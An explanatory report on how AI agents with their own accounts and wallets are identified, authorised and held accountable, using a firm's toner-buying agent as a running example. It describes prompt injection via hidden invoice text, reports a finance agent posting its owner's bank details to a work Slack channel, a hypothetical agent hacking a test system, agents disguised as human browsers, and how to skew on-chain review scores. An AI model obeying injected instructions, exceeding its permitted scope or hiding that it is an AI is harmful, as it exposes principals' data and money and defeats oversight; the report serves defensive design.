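# AI agents with their own identities, accounts and wallets: how they are identified, authorised and held accountable

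## What it means for an AI agent to have an account of its own

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Many agents work inside an account that belongs to a person. Since 2025 companies have also begun to give agents accounts of their own, with a login and an email address, and some agents can now pay for what they order. Anyone who deals with such an agent needs to know which agent it is, whom it acts for, what it may do, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

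Suppose a small firm runs an agent that buys supplies such as packaging, printer toner and a few software subscriptions. The firm has given it a name, a login, a mailbox, a wallet and a budget of $500 a month. An ordinary chatbot could recommend a toner cartridge and draft the order, but a person would have to place it. This agent can place the order and pay for it itself. Its name is in the staff directory, so colleagues can send it requests and suppliers know whom to ask for. Its login gives it access to the firm's stock records and the suppliers' ordering pages at any hour. Its mailbox receives quotes, invoices and the confirmation links that websites send to new customers. Its wallet is software that holds the keys or payment tokens it needs to move money. The budget lets it pay without asking each time. ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026) describes a more restricted arrangement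 in the first version of ChatGPT Wallet, which requires the user to approve every purchase.

A mailbox also lets strangers reach the agent. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text that the agent will read, intending the agent to follow them. An invoice might include a line in white type on a white page telling the agent to forward the month's other invoices to an outside address, and the agent may comply as though the firm had written it.

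An agent's wallet may hold stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Whoever has the right cryptographic key can send them, and a program can have that key without a bank opening an account in anyone's name.

### The parties and the checks

Even a $30 toner order placed by a firm's AI agent involves several parties. The provider supplies the model or the agent product. The operator, which might be an outside IT contractor, configures and runs the agent. The principal is the party the agent acts for, in this case the firm. The toner shop and the firm's bank are relying parties, because each must decide whether to trust the agent. These roles can overlap; for example, a bank that builds agents for its own back office is both operator and principal.

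Identity means which agent this is, for example the firm's purchasing agent rather than the bookkeeper's assistant that runs on the same model. Authentication means checking that whoever presents a credential is entitled to use it, as the shop does when the agent signs in. A credential is anything that proves identity or permission, such as a password, key, token or signed certificate. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do, as when the payment service declines a $700 order because the limit is $500. Attribution means tracing an action to the agent and to the person or firm legally responsible for it. If forty cartridges arrive that nobody remembers ordering, the tracing starts at a log entry and should end at the firm.

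One check can succeed while the others fail. A thief who copies the agent's key will pass authentication. The agent itself may order the wrong cartridges and still pass authorisation because the purchase is within its budget. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A monthly limit of $500 caps the firm's losses but does not ensure that the toner fits the printer.

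### Three ways to hold an account

The quickest way to set up an agent is to let it use a person's account. The person may hand over a password, or click "allow" to create an OAuth grant, which gives one piece of software standing permission to use an account on another. Nudge Security, a company that tracks which AI tools its customers' staff use, found that agents often run on the grant or key of the employee who built them. Among its customers with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), though one vendor's customers may not represent organisations in general. An agent that a sales manager builds this way can reach whatever the manager can reach, and its access may stay the same when the manager changes jobs. The logs show the agent's actions under the manager's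 name, which is a weakness however many agents an organisation has.

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) retells a case from Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company. Mac set up a "CFO" agent to write a monthly report on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in his company's "Exec-team" Slack channel. Nobody had attacked the agent. Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and they all shared the same connections, so the CFO agent could post there even though its access to the bank was read-only.

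The purchasing agent, by contrast, has its own account under a named principal. Microsoft offers a similar agent, called an "AI teammate", to customers in a preview programme. Such an agent can have a mailbox, a directory entry and an assigned manager. Administrators grant it access directly, rather than letting it inherit the access of whoever writes to it, and the system keeps a separate audit trail for it. In one of Microsoft's examples, which closely resembles the invented firm, employees email purchase requests to a procurement agent, which consults the finance systems and replies with an approval or passes the request up. Microsoft's open-source project *Entrabot Identity Research* does much the same for an agent on a person's own computer. The agent signs in by itself and records its audit events under its own ID.

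If Mac's reporting agent had held an account like this, with access only to the bank data and one private chat, it could not have reached the company's Slack. But that depends on somebody setting the permissions narrowly. And a manager's name in a directory doesn't prove that the manager reads the logs.

Finally, an ownerless agent keeps running although no identifiable person controls it or answers for it. A mild version already exists in ordinary commerce. In *The next trillion users need an identity*, Singh describes a sign-up process that his company AgentMail, which sells mailboxes for agents, worked out with the company Telnyx. Without any human taking part, an agent with no email address creates its own inbox, opens the verification link and receives an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another's service. Telnyx limits the agent to a trial account and runs fuller checks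 when a human later links to it. Someone presumably started the agent, but it has a working account before anyone tells Telnyx who that is. An agent using a borrowed account can also gradually become ownerless if the employee who clicked "allow" leaves the firm and nobody withdraws the permission.

### From service accounts to digital employees

Programs had accounts long before language models existed. A service account belongs to software, such as the program that backs up a company's files every night. For decades, trading programs have sent orders to exchanges from accounts in a firm's name, with no person approving each order. Microsoft compares an agent with its own application identity and administrator-approved permissions to a service application.

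An agent can log in the way a backup program does, with a service account, but its behaviour is harder to predict. Because an agent chooses its steps, a list of its permissions describes only what it could do, whereas for a backup program, which repeats fixed steps, the list comes close to describing what it will do. Some systems also accept only users, not service accounts, so Microsoft has added a special type of user account for agents that must act as a user. Microsoft first publicly described these "agentic users", which have email addresses and places in the organisation chart, in a November 2025 post that it soon withdrew (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

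In April 2025 Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that "virtual employees" with their own memories, roles, accounts and passwords would begin to appear on corporate networks within a year. Axios reported in *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025) that he thought companies had yet to work out how to secure such accounts, how much network access to give them, and who is responsible for managing what they do. His example was an agent that, while carrying out a task, hacks into the company's system for testing new code. A person who did that would face punishment, but Clinton asked who is responsible when an agent does it after running for a couple of weeks.

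In 2024 Lattice, which makes performance-management software, proposed treating AI bots as staff by giving them places in organisation charts, but it dropped the proposal after complaints.

The bank BNY went ahead anyway, and faster than Clinton had forecast. Fast Company (2025), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that by July 2025 the bank had built two AI "personas" with individual logins, one for coding and one for validating payment instructions, and was planning to give them email. Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had more than 100 of them by October, and that its chief executive, Robin Vince, said a login ID and an email address let each of them work inside the bank's systems essentially as a human would. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) put the number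 at 134 in February 2026, alongside roughly 48,100 people.

These agents have less independence than the title of employee suggests. Microsoft, which supplies the bank with software and has a reason to praise the results, describes the first agent that BNY built for payments. It reads the address on a cross-border payment, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person, who reviews it before it goes on. The manager in charge says validations that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds. The agent has an employee number, a login and a supervisor, but its work still needs human review, so in that one respect it has less freedom than the invented purchasing agent with its $500.

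Other companies now sell agents as colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, gives everyone in a company access to a single Claude "identity" in Slack, so one employee can hand a half-finished task to another (Fortune, 2026). A log that shows only "Claude" would not show which employee asked for the work. Google followed in October with an agent that can have its own Workspace account, email address, calendar and file storage, according to StartupCafe's *Google Cloud lansează un agent Gemini AI pentru muncă* (2026). In *When AI becomes ‘Sally from accounts’*, Sandle (2026) warns that a name, a job title and a personality may make such software easier to use but also dangerously easy to trust. A supplier who gets an email from "Sally" may well assume that a person has looked at the order.

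### Personal agents and Clark's questions

Agents with wide access reached private users in early 2026 through an open-source program called OpenClaw. It could act on everything on its user's computer, and enthusiasts left it running around the clock. At the end of January, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht and his own OpenClaw agent built Moltbook, a discussion site on which only agents were supposed to post. Five days after he began, the site claimed 1.5 million agents as users. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fakes, that readers often could not tell whether an agent or a human had written a message, and that a misconfigured database had exposed the agents' login tokens. It also applies the blogger Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" to OpenClaw, which had access to private data, read material from strangers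 and could send messages out. Together, these three conditions are enough for a prompt injection to steal data. The purchasing agent also meets them, because it has a mailbox and access to stock records.

At the start of February, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about Moltbook in *Into the mist*, published in his newsletter Import AI. He compares the site to a Wright brothers demonstration, an early and clumsy proof that something works. He asks what happens when people combine cryptocurrency with agents so that the agents can trade with one another, and when humans and agents can post bounties (offers of payment for completing a stated task) for each other. He also asks what happens when someone trains new models on such a site, and whether agents might use it to coordinate or to influence agents that arrive later. He argues that once open-weight models, which anyone can download and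 run, are good enough to support such agents, companies will no longer be able to control the agents through their own platforms, and the agents will spread as far as the available computing power allows.

Clark phrases these as questions but adds that all of it will happen, and unusually fast. Moltbook is weak evidence for that, because many of its most striking episodes were doubtful. Later products support his predictions about trading better than those about loss of control. Agents can look for human workers on sites such as RentAHuman, and Visa has launched an experimental wallet that lets agents take paid tasks and earn a dollar stablecoin. But the owner must add a Visa card to verify the agent, and by default the agent asks its owner before every payment, as CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD* reports. Personal agents have meanwhile become a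 mass product. People have downloaded Muse, which Meta introduced in September 2026, millions of times, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026).

### Who stands behind the action

Visa wants a card on file because accounts and payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person or a company is behind each action. A website that emails a confirmation link treats the click as a sign of a customer, although the Telnyx sign-up shows that the click proves only control of a mailbox. A bank checks its customer when it opens the account, and afterwards generally treats a payment with the right credential as the customer's own. If the payment goes wrong, there is somebody to question, sue or ask for the money back. An agent can supply the click and the credential, but existing US law has no way to hold the agent itself responsible, as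 PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. Amazon has blocked shopping by agents partly on the ground that they represent undisclosed third parties using customers' accounts, according to The Business Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*.

Ayers and Singh disagree about what follows from this. Ayers, in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, holds that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the human or organisational identity behind it, and wants "Know Your Agent" checks built on the checks banks already run on customers. Singh thinks the industry has confused identity with security. He grants that credentials that expire within minutes are good security, but holds that trust grows from a record of conduct at a lasting address. Each has a commercial interest in his own proposal, since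 Ayers runs an identity-verification company and Singh sells the addresses. They are also solving different problems. A track record helps the toner shop predict how the agent will behave next month, but it doesn't give the shop anyone to claim against.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that agents don't need money of their own, and that a purchasing agent should instead draw on restricted funds that still belong to the firm. This would make it clearer whose money is at stake, and perhaps who should answer for it, but it would hardly change the shop's position. The shop would still see a valid login and a payment that clears, which don't show whether the firm wanted forty cartridges or whether the email that led to the order came from a colleague or a stranger.

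## How an agent proves which agent it is

The toner shop needs to check that an order comes from the firm's purchasing agent. If the agent signs in with a password or an API key, the shop learns only that the sender has the secret, and anyone who copies the secret can send it too. A pair of cryptographic keys allows a better check. The private key, which never leaves the firm, makes digital signatures that anyone with a copy of the freely shared public key can check. Authentication takes four steps.

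1. Software on the firm's server generates the key pair and stores the private key where only the agent's program can use it.
2. A party that the shop trusts checks who controls the public key and signs a certificate, a short statement such as "this key belongs to this firm's purchasing agent until 31 December".
3. When the agent connects, the shop sends a challenge, which is a random number *n* that it has never used before. The agent's program signs the number with its private key *sk* and returns the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n*) along with the certificate.
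4. The shop takes the public key *pk* from the certificate and computes Verify(*pk*, *n*, *s*), which comes out true only if the matching private key produced *s*. It also checks the issuer's signature on the certificate, the expiry date, and whether anyone has revoked it.

Because the number is new each time, a thief who records the exchange cannot reuse the old signature. The shop now knows that something with access to the private key has just answered, but it relies solely on the issuer's statement that the key belongs to the firm's agent. The exchange doesn't show which model picked the cartridges, what instructions the model had, or whether the firm wanted to buy them.

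*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, concludes that every current mechanism authenticates the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but leaves its "content" unchecked. The content is the model, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the intent behind the next action. A prompt injection can make an agent exceed its mandate moments after it passes the check. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that a key does not guarantee who the human operator is or that the agent's code is intact.

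404 Media reported that Moltbook's exposed database let anyone take control of the agents on the site and post whatever they wanted, so a post under an agent's name could have come from a stranger. Signed posts would have been harder to fake, if the private keys were not in the same database. Even a valid signature would not show that the agent wrote the text, since an owner can write a post and tell the agent to publish it.

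### Copies, updates and shared keys

Software has no face to compare with a passport, and it is easy to copy. If the firm runs twenty copies of its purchasing agent with the same key, the shop cannot tell them apart. One copy might read an invoice containing malicious instructions and start misbehaving while the others work normally. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about infrastructure for agents, point out that people can also fork an agent into different versions or merge it with another. They want an ID system that can track which agents came from which, and that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

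Many organisations do not yet give each agent its own key. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the purchasing agent and the bookkeeper's assistant share a key, the shop cannot tell from its records which one placed an order, and revoking the key stops both.

An agent can also change while its key stays the same. Suppose the firm's IT contractor switches the purchasing agent to a cheaper model by editing one line of a configuration file, and leaves the private key, certificate and mailbox unchanged. When the agent next orders toner, its signature verifies, and the shop recognises a customer that has placed thirty sensible orders since the spring. But the old model placed those orders, so that record doesn't protect the shop if the new model confuses single cartridges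 with boxes of ten.

This can happen without the contractor, because a provider can update a model and keep its name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observed in *IDs for AI Systems* that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document describing the system.

Chan and colleagues think the part of an identifier that refers to the system should change whenever the underlying model does. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft proposal and not an adopted standard, calls for nearly the opposite for agents with physical bodies, an identity that persists across software updates. The two approaches suit different purposes. If a firm's agent orders toner from a shop, the firm owes the money whichever model placed the order, so the bill needs a lasting identity. But to judge whether the order is likely to be a mistake, the shop would need to know whether the model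 had changed.

When an agent's model is replaced, someone has to report the change truthfully. One proposal puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so a replacement model would not match. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) object in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an outside issuer must vouch for the hash. An attacker who compromises the issuer can get it to vouch for the replacement too.

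The proposed ABCD framework has four layers. The algorithmic fingerprint ties the agent's identity to a particular model. The behavioural fingerprint compares how the agent performs over time with what that model should do, and is meant to catch an operator who builds a good reputation with one model and then secretly substitutes another. The cryptographic identity is a key of the kind described above. The delegation layer ties the agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited period.

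This layer is also the most open to doubt. Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same agent can do materially different things when given the same prompt. A test loose enough to tolerate that variation may miss a careful substitution. The algorithmic fingerprint is also impractical for a firm that rents its model over the internet, because the firm cannot hash parameters it never sees.

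*Binding Agent ID* proposes treating the program itself as the agent's identity and attaching a cryptographic proof that exactly this program ran. The proof would reveal altered code, but not an attack that leaves the code unchanged, such as instructions hidden in an invoice as white text on a white page.

### What the main designs tie a key to

Nearly all the designs in use or under discussion use keys like the purchasing agent's. They differ in who vouches for the key and what the key represents.

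| Design | Who issues the identity | What it is tied to | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | The organisation that runs the servers | A running program on a known machine | Outsiders may not trust the issuer, and the model can change unnoticed |
| Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth) | The provider, which publishes its own key | The provider's product | The signature need not show whose agent it is |
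| Agent cards | The operator | A service address and a list of skills | An operator can publish false claims |
| Verifiable credentials with decentralised identifiers | The agent's side makes the identifier; outside issuers sign claims about it | A key and the claims | The shop may not know the issuer, and new identifiers cost almost nothing |
| ERC-8004 | A program on a blockchain, without review | A transferable token | Empty entries, fake reviews, resale |

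SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, treats an agent as a workload, or running program. Its companion software, SPIRE, runs on each server and inspects any process that requests a credential. It can check the process's user ID, cloud account and software package hash, so a rogue program on the same server cannot get an agent's credential just by asking for it. The credentials are short-lived, and two programs that hold them can verify each other without sharing a password. If the model is inside the software package, replacing it changes the hash, and SPIRE will refuse the credential if it is configured to require the original hash. If the agent calls a model on a provider's servers, SPIRE's checks do not detect when that model is replaced.

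Otsuka and colleagues rated ten standards, guidelines and regulations, and judged only SPIFFE, together with a related effort called WIMSE, ready for production. They report that the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE. It works best for agents inside one organisation, because the firm's own stock system can recognise the firm's credentials, but the toner shop has no particular reason to. A newer draft, AIMS, would combine SPIFFE with credentials that name the agent's owner, but its security section still read "TODO Security" when they reviewed it.

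Signed web requests are better suited to dealing with strangers. An ordinary browser identifies itself with a line of text called the user-agent string. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) notes that this line carries no cryptographic guarantee, so any program can claim to be Chrome. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent instead signs every request, and a website can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Web Bot Auth is an effort to make such signatures common practice for bots and agents. A valid signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which of its many users the agent represents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes adding signed lines that state the user and the agent's purpose, such as personal use. The signature would show who stated the purpose, but the website would still have to decide whether to believe it.

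An agent card is a small file that describes an agent in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. It is published at a standard address on the operator's website and lists the agent's name, its skills and how to authenticate to it. The operator may sign the card so that others can't alter it undetected. However, nobody else checks the contents, so a malicious operator can publish a signed card with false claims.

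Verifiable credentials are signed statements that others make about an agent's identifier. The agent's software creates this decentralised identifier from its own public key, without needing anyone's permission. A chamber of commerce might certify that a firm exists, and the firm might certify that the agent buys supplies on its behalf. The agent presents these statements to a shop, and some versions let it prove a single fact, such as "a registered business stands behind this agent", without revealing the rest. The shop still has to decide whether it trusts the chamber of commerce. A statement that the agent may spend $500 is a matter of delegation, which uses separate tokens and raises separate problems.

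In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to work out how such standards fit together. In February 2026 it sought public comment on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed or last only for one task, and how an organisation can tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper lists SPIFFE and several access standards as candidates for a demonstration, and a practice guide is to follow.

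Comments closed on 2 April, and NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk Galluzzo is due to give in November. The entry describes the demonstration as planned, so the work has moved beyond consultation but has not yet produced guidance. The first stage would not help the toner shop much, because Booth and colleagues limit it to agents inside enterprises. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and the shop must treat the purchasing agent as one of these.

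### An open register and its reviews

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registers of agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, meant for parties that don't know each other. It has been running on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent for a small network fee, and the agent gets a number and a token, which can point to a file listing its services. Anyone except the agent's owner and authorised operators can leave feedback in a second register. This feedback is meant to form a public version of the track record that Singh, the mailbox seller, wants agents to build.

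The token is transferable, so an identity can change owners. A transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation that somebody else earned. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many transfers, though not necessarily sales of reputations. One account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses, which looks more like a platform handing out new identities than a series of sales.

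A study of every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026 found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file at all. Another study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, cited in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), also found many registrations and little activity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should connect its operator, model version, wallet authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour; a token without a file connects almost none of these.

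The feedback is in worse shape. Reviewers may choose their own scales, so the same label, "review", covers scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, while other entries record revenue in dollars. The register's built-in summary averages whatever numbers the caller selects. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*. One further rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero. The contract would accept it, because it allows values as large as 10 to the power of 38.

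Capping each rating at 100 slows the attack, but it remains cheap. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four perfect scores to raise its average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on each chain needs only one perfect score to reach 90. Submitting that score cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base.

Depending on the chain, between 98.7% and 100% of the reviews cite neither a payment nor a task, so they give no evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. Many reviewers may also be Sybils, meaning accounts that one party controls. A possible sign of this is that several reviewers first received money from the same address. This test flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing the flagged reviewers' reviews left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none.

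These percentages estimate coordination but don't prove fraud. Unrelated people can have the same first funder, for instance if both withdrew money from the same exchange. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews for comparison, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which suggests automated filling of the register as much as targeted promotion. The reviews' lack of evidence of a transaction is a serious problem in itself, and that finding doesn't depend on the funding analysis.

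The standard's designers warned against averaging unfiltered reviews and expected others to build better scoring on top. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buying agent that turns the public score directly into a decision to pay can put any amount at risk, because the register sets no limit. The sums are small so far, with the median agent on Base having received about $0.70 in the payments Xiong and colleagues could attribute. They did not try to establish whether fake reviews had caused losses. The third part of the standard, a register of independent checks on agents' work, might help, but Xiong and colleagues found no live deployment of it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left it out for much the same reason.

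Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, replacing the average with a median, and limiting how much each reviewer can affect a score. The limit would have to apply to each principal rather than each address, since a new address costs almost nothing. But counting principals requires some information about who is behind each address, which ERC-8004 does not require.

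### IDs that lead to a responsible person

In a 2024 paper, Alan Chan and his co-authors proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent with its own user and history. The ID consists of an identifier and a set of attributes, which might include a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and links to any other instances that the agent created or that created it.

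Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who sets up an agent to make fraudulent phone calls. That agent starts several others, perhaps through different providers, and the telephone company logs the ID of each calling agent. When victims complain, investigators follow the links from the calling agents to the original one and, with a warrant if necessary, to its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that tracing internet addresses might achieve the same result more slowly.

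*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with the person responsible for an agent. It describes "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could keep it and release it when there is a legal reason, much as an internet provider can identify a subscriber for a criminal investigation.

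The workshop that Hadfield and colleagues describe turned this into a fuller design in August 2026. The agent registers with a third party, which records its principal and gives it a pseudonymous identifier. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be used to trace the owner. A separate profile could show which model the agent uses, whom it acts for and what it may do.

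Both groups want agents to identify themselves more fully when more is at stake. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified for large financial transactions and for contact with humans, and would let agents without them keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate. Hadfield and colleagues note that people must show identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash, and suggest that agents provide more identification when they open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. The toner shop could accept a prepaid $30 order without asking anything, check that an identifier exists before offering credit, and ask who the principal is before accepting an order for $5,000.

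An agent's identifier can reveal its user even if it doesn't include a name. The times and details of the agent's activity may show whose it is, and outsiders could follow an ID from site to site as advertisers do with cookies. A leaked log could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting with prompt injections and which websites they visit. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that where a person may browse anonymously, their agent should be able to show that it is authorised without revealing by whom. Hadfield and colleagues would put sensitive records in escrow and disclose them only through legal process. These measures protect users from the shops they deal with, but the registry would still hold a list connecting pseudonyms to people, which a thief or an overreaching government would want.

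An attacker might alter an agent's ID on its way to a shop, invent one in a respectable issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Existing encryption and signatures can deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends, and an attacker who steals the private key can still get around it. Chan and colleagues worry that investigators could then accuse an innocent user, and advise against relying on an ID as the only evidence. Legitimate owners can also lend their IDs, or buy something and pass it on, as when an adult buys alcohol for a minor.

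Issuers can fail as well. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because sites with more to hide had more to gain from a seal.

**Operators who decline to register.** Evidence suggests that few operators voluntarily make their agents identifiable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agent products as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and internet address ranges that websites could use to recognise them. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from local or residential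 addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its requests.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the products, so some agents may identify themselves in undocumented ways. But some of the missing identification is deliberate. Browser Use, one of the products, advertises that its agent gets around anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

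Operators who want to stay hidden have the strongest reason not to register, and people who run an open model on their own machine have no provider to issue them an ID. For people willing to register, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made website certificates easy to obtain. For everyone else, they rely on pressure from the services that agents need. A telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID, and a payment service could limit its transactions. This works only if the service can tell that its customer is an agent, which is hard when the agent's traffic looks like Chrome on a home connection. Competing services would also have to require IDs, and governments might have to compel them.

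## How an agent is given authority, and how it is taken away

After the toner shop has checked that an order comes from the firm's purchasing agent, it still needs to know what the firm allows that agent to do. The shop cannot find out if the office manager gives the agent her password for the shop's website, because the agent can then do whatever she can and its orders appear under her name. She cannot attach a $500 limit to the password. To shut the agent out, she has to change the password, which also locks out any colleague who uses it. Banks generally refuse shared passwords for similar reasons.

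A delegated token is a signed record of a limited permission. It can identify the agent separately from the manager, allow only some actions and expire automatically. The manager can cancel it without changing her password.

### An OAuth delegation, step by step

OAuth, the standard behind the "allow" button, is the usual way to issue such tokens. An ordinary OAuth token does not have to identify the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) describes a way to add the agent's identity. A toner order would work as follows.

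1. The agent's software tries to place an order. The shop's ordering service refuses, because the request has no valid token.
2. The software opens the shop's authorisation page in the office manager's browser. The request identifies the agent and lists the permissions it needs.
3. The manager signs in, reads the request and approves it. The shop's authorisation server sends back a code that works only once.
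4. The software returns the code along with the agent's own credential. The server checks that this is the agent the manager approved, so a different agent cannot use her consent.
5. The server issues a signed access token, which lasts one hour in the draft's example.
6. The software sends the token with the order. The ordering service checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, and records both the manager and the agent in its log.

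A simplified token for the purchasing agent might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The shop's authorisation server | Tells the ordering service whose signature to check |
| Subject | The office manager, for the firm | Whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The firm's purchasing agent | Who is making the request |
| Audience | The shop's ordering service | Other services should refuse the token |
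| Scope | Read the catalogue, place orders | Permitted actions |
| Limits | Printer supplies, at most $500 in October | Narrower conditions on those actions |
| Valid | 10:00 to 11:00 on 7 October | When the token works |
| Token number | 48213 | Lets people match log entries |

The limits need an extension to OAuth, because OAuth's standard scopes are broad labels such as "place orders". A token is also fixed text, so it cannot keep a running total. The toner shop can count what the agent spends there, but if a stationery shop has issued a similar token, the agent could spend $500 at each. To hold it to $500 overall, somebody has to add up its spending at both shops, which is one purpose of the mandates used in payment systems.

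Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft expired in February 2026 without becoming a standard. In a later draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that many existing systems infer who is acting from the registration of the software that requested the token. Those systems can't tell which agent acted when several share one registration, so a firm that wants its log to name both the user and the agent has to make sure its systems record them.

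*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller arrangement with three tokens. One identifies the user and another describes the agent. The third, a delegation token signed by the user, refers to the other two and lists the permissions and an expiry time. The shop can therefore check that a particular person knowingly authorised a particular agent.

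The agent's own token can also list what the agent cannot do. South and colleagues give the example of a physician's agent that can read text but cannot process video. It logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials and produces a diagnosis without the specialist's video assessment. If the token had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a human for review.

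Someone also has to turn the firm's wishes into rules that software can enforce. A language model can try to follow "buy what the office needs, within reason", but the shop cannot check an order against it. South and colleagues propose having a model translate the plain instruction into a structured rule, such as a list of permitted shops and product categories. The user then corrects and approves the rule, and ordinary software enforces it. This works better for things people can list, such as folders or shops, than for open-ended tasks. They leave open how reliably models translate these instructions, so the firm depends on the manager to notice if "printer supplies" has become "all products".

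### When one agent hires another

The purchasing agent may use other agents. Suppose it asks a sourcing agent, run by another company, to find the cheapest cartridge, and the sourcing agent uses a third agent to handle the checkout. Each link should only be able to narrow the authority it received. If *G*₁, *G*₂, …, *G*ₙ are the grants along the chain, the last agent's permissions *P*ₙ must satisfy

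*P*ₙ ⊆ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

The last agent in a chain of grants may do only what every grant in the chain allows. Its spending limit is the lowest amount in any of those grants, and its end date is the earliest.

| Grant | Actions | Shops | Limit | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to purchasing agent | Read stock records, read catalogues, place orders | A, B, C | $500 | 31 October |
| Purchasing agent to sourcing agent | Read catalogues, place orders | A, B | $120 | 16 October |
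| Sourcing agent to checkout agent | Place orders, request refunds | B, D | $200 | 20 October |
| Most the checkout agent may do | Place orders | B | $120 | 16 October |

The sourcing agent tried to pass on refunds, shop D, a $200 limit and four extra days, but it had not been granted any of these itself. A server that enforces the rule would either refuse the third grant or reduce it to the permissions in the last row.

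If the purchasing agent passed on its full token, the checkout agent could read the firm's stock records and spend $500 at any of three shops for as long as the token lasted. As with a shared key, the shop could not tell the two agents apart, and the firm could not cut off one without the other. Tying a token to a private key stops this kind of sharing, because the checkout agent would also need the key.

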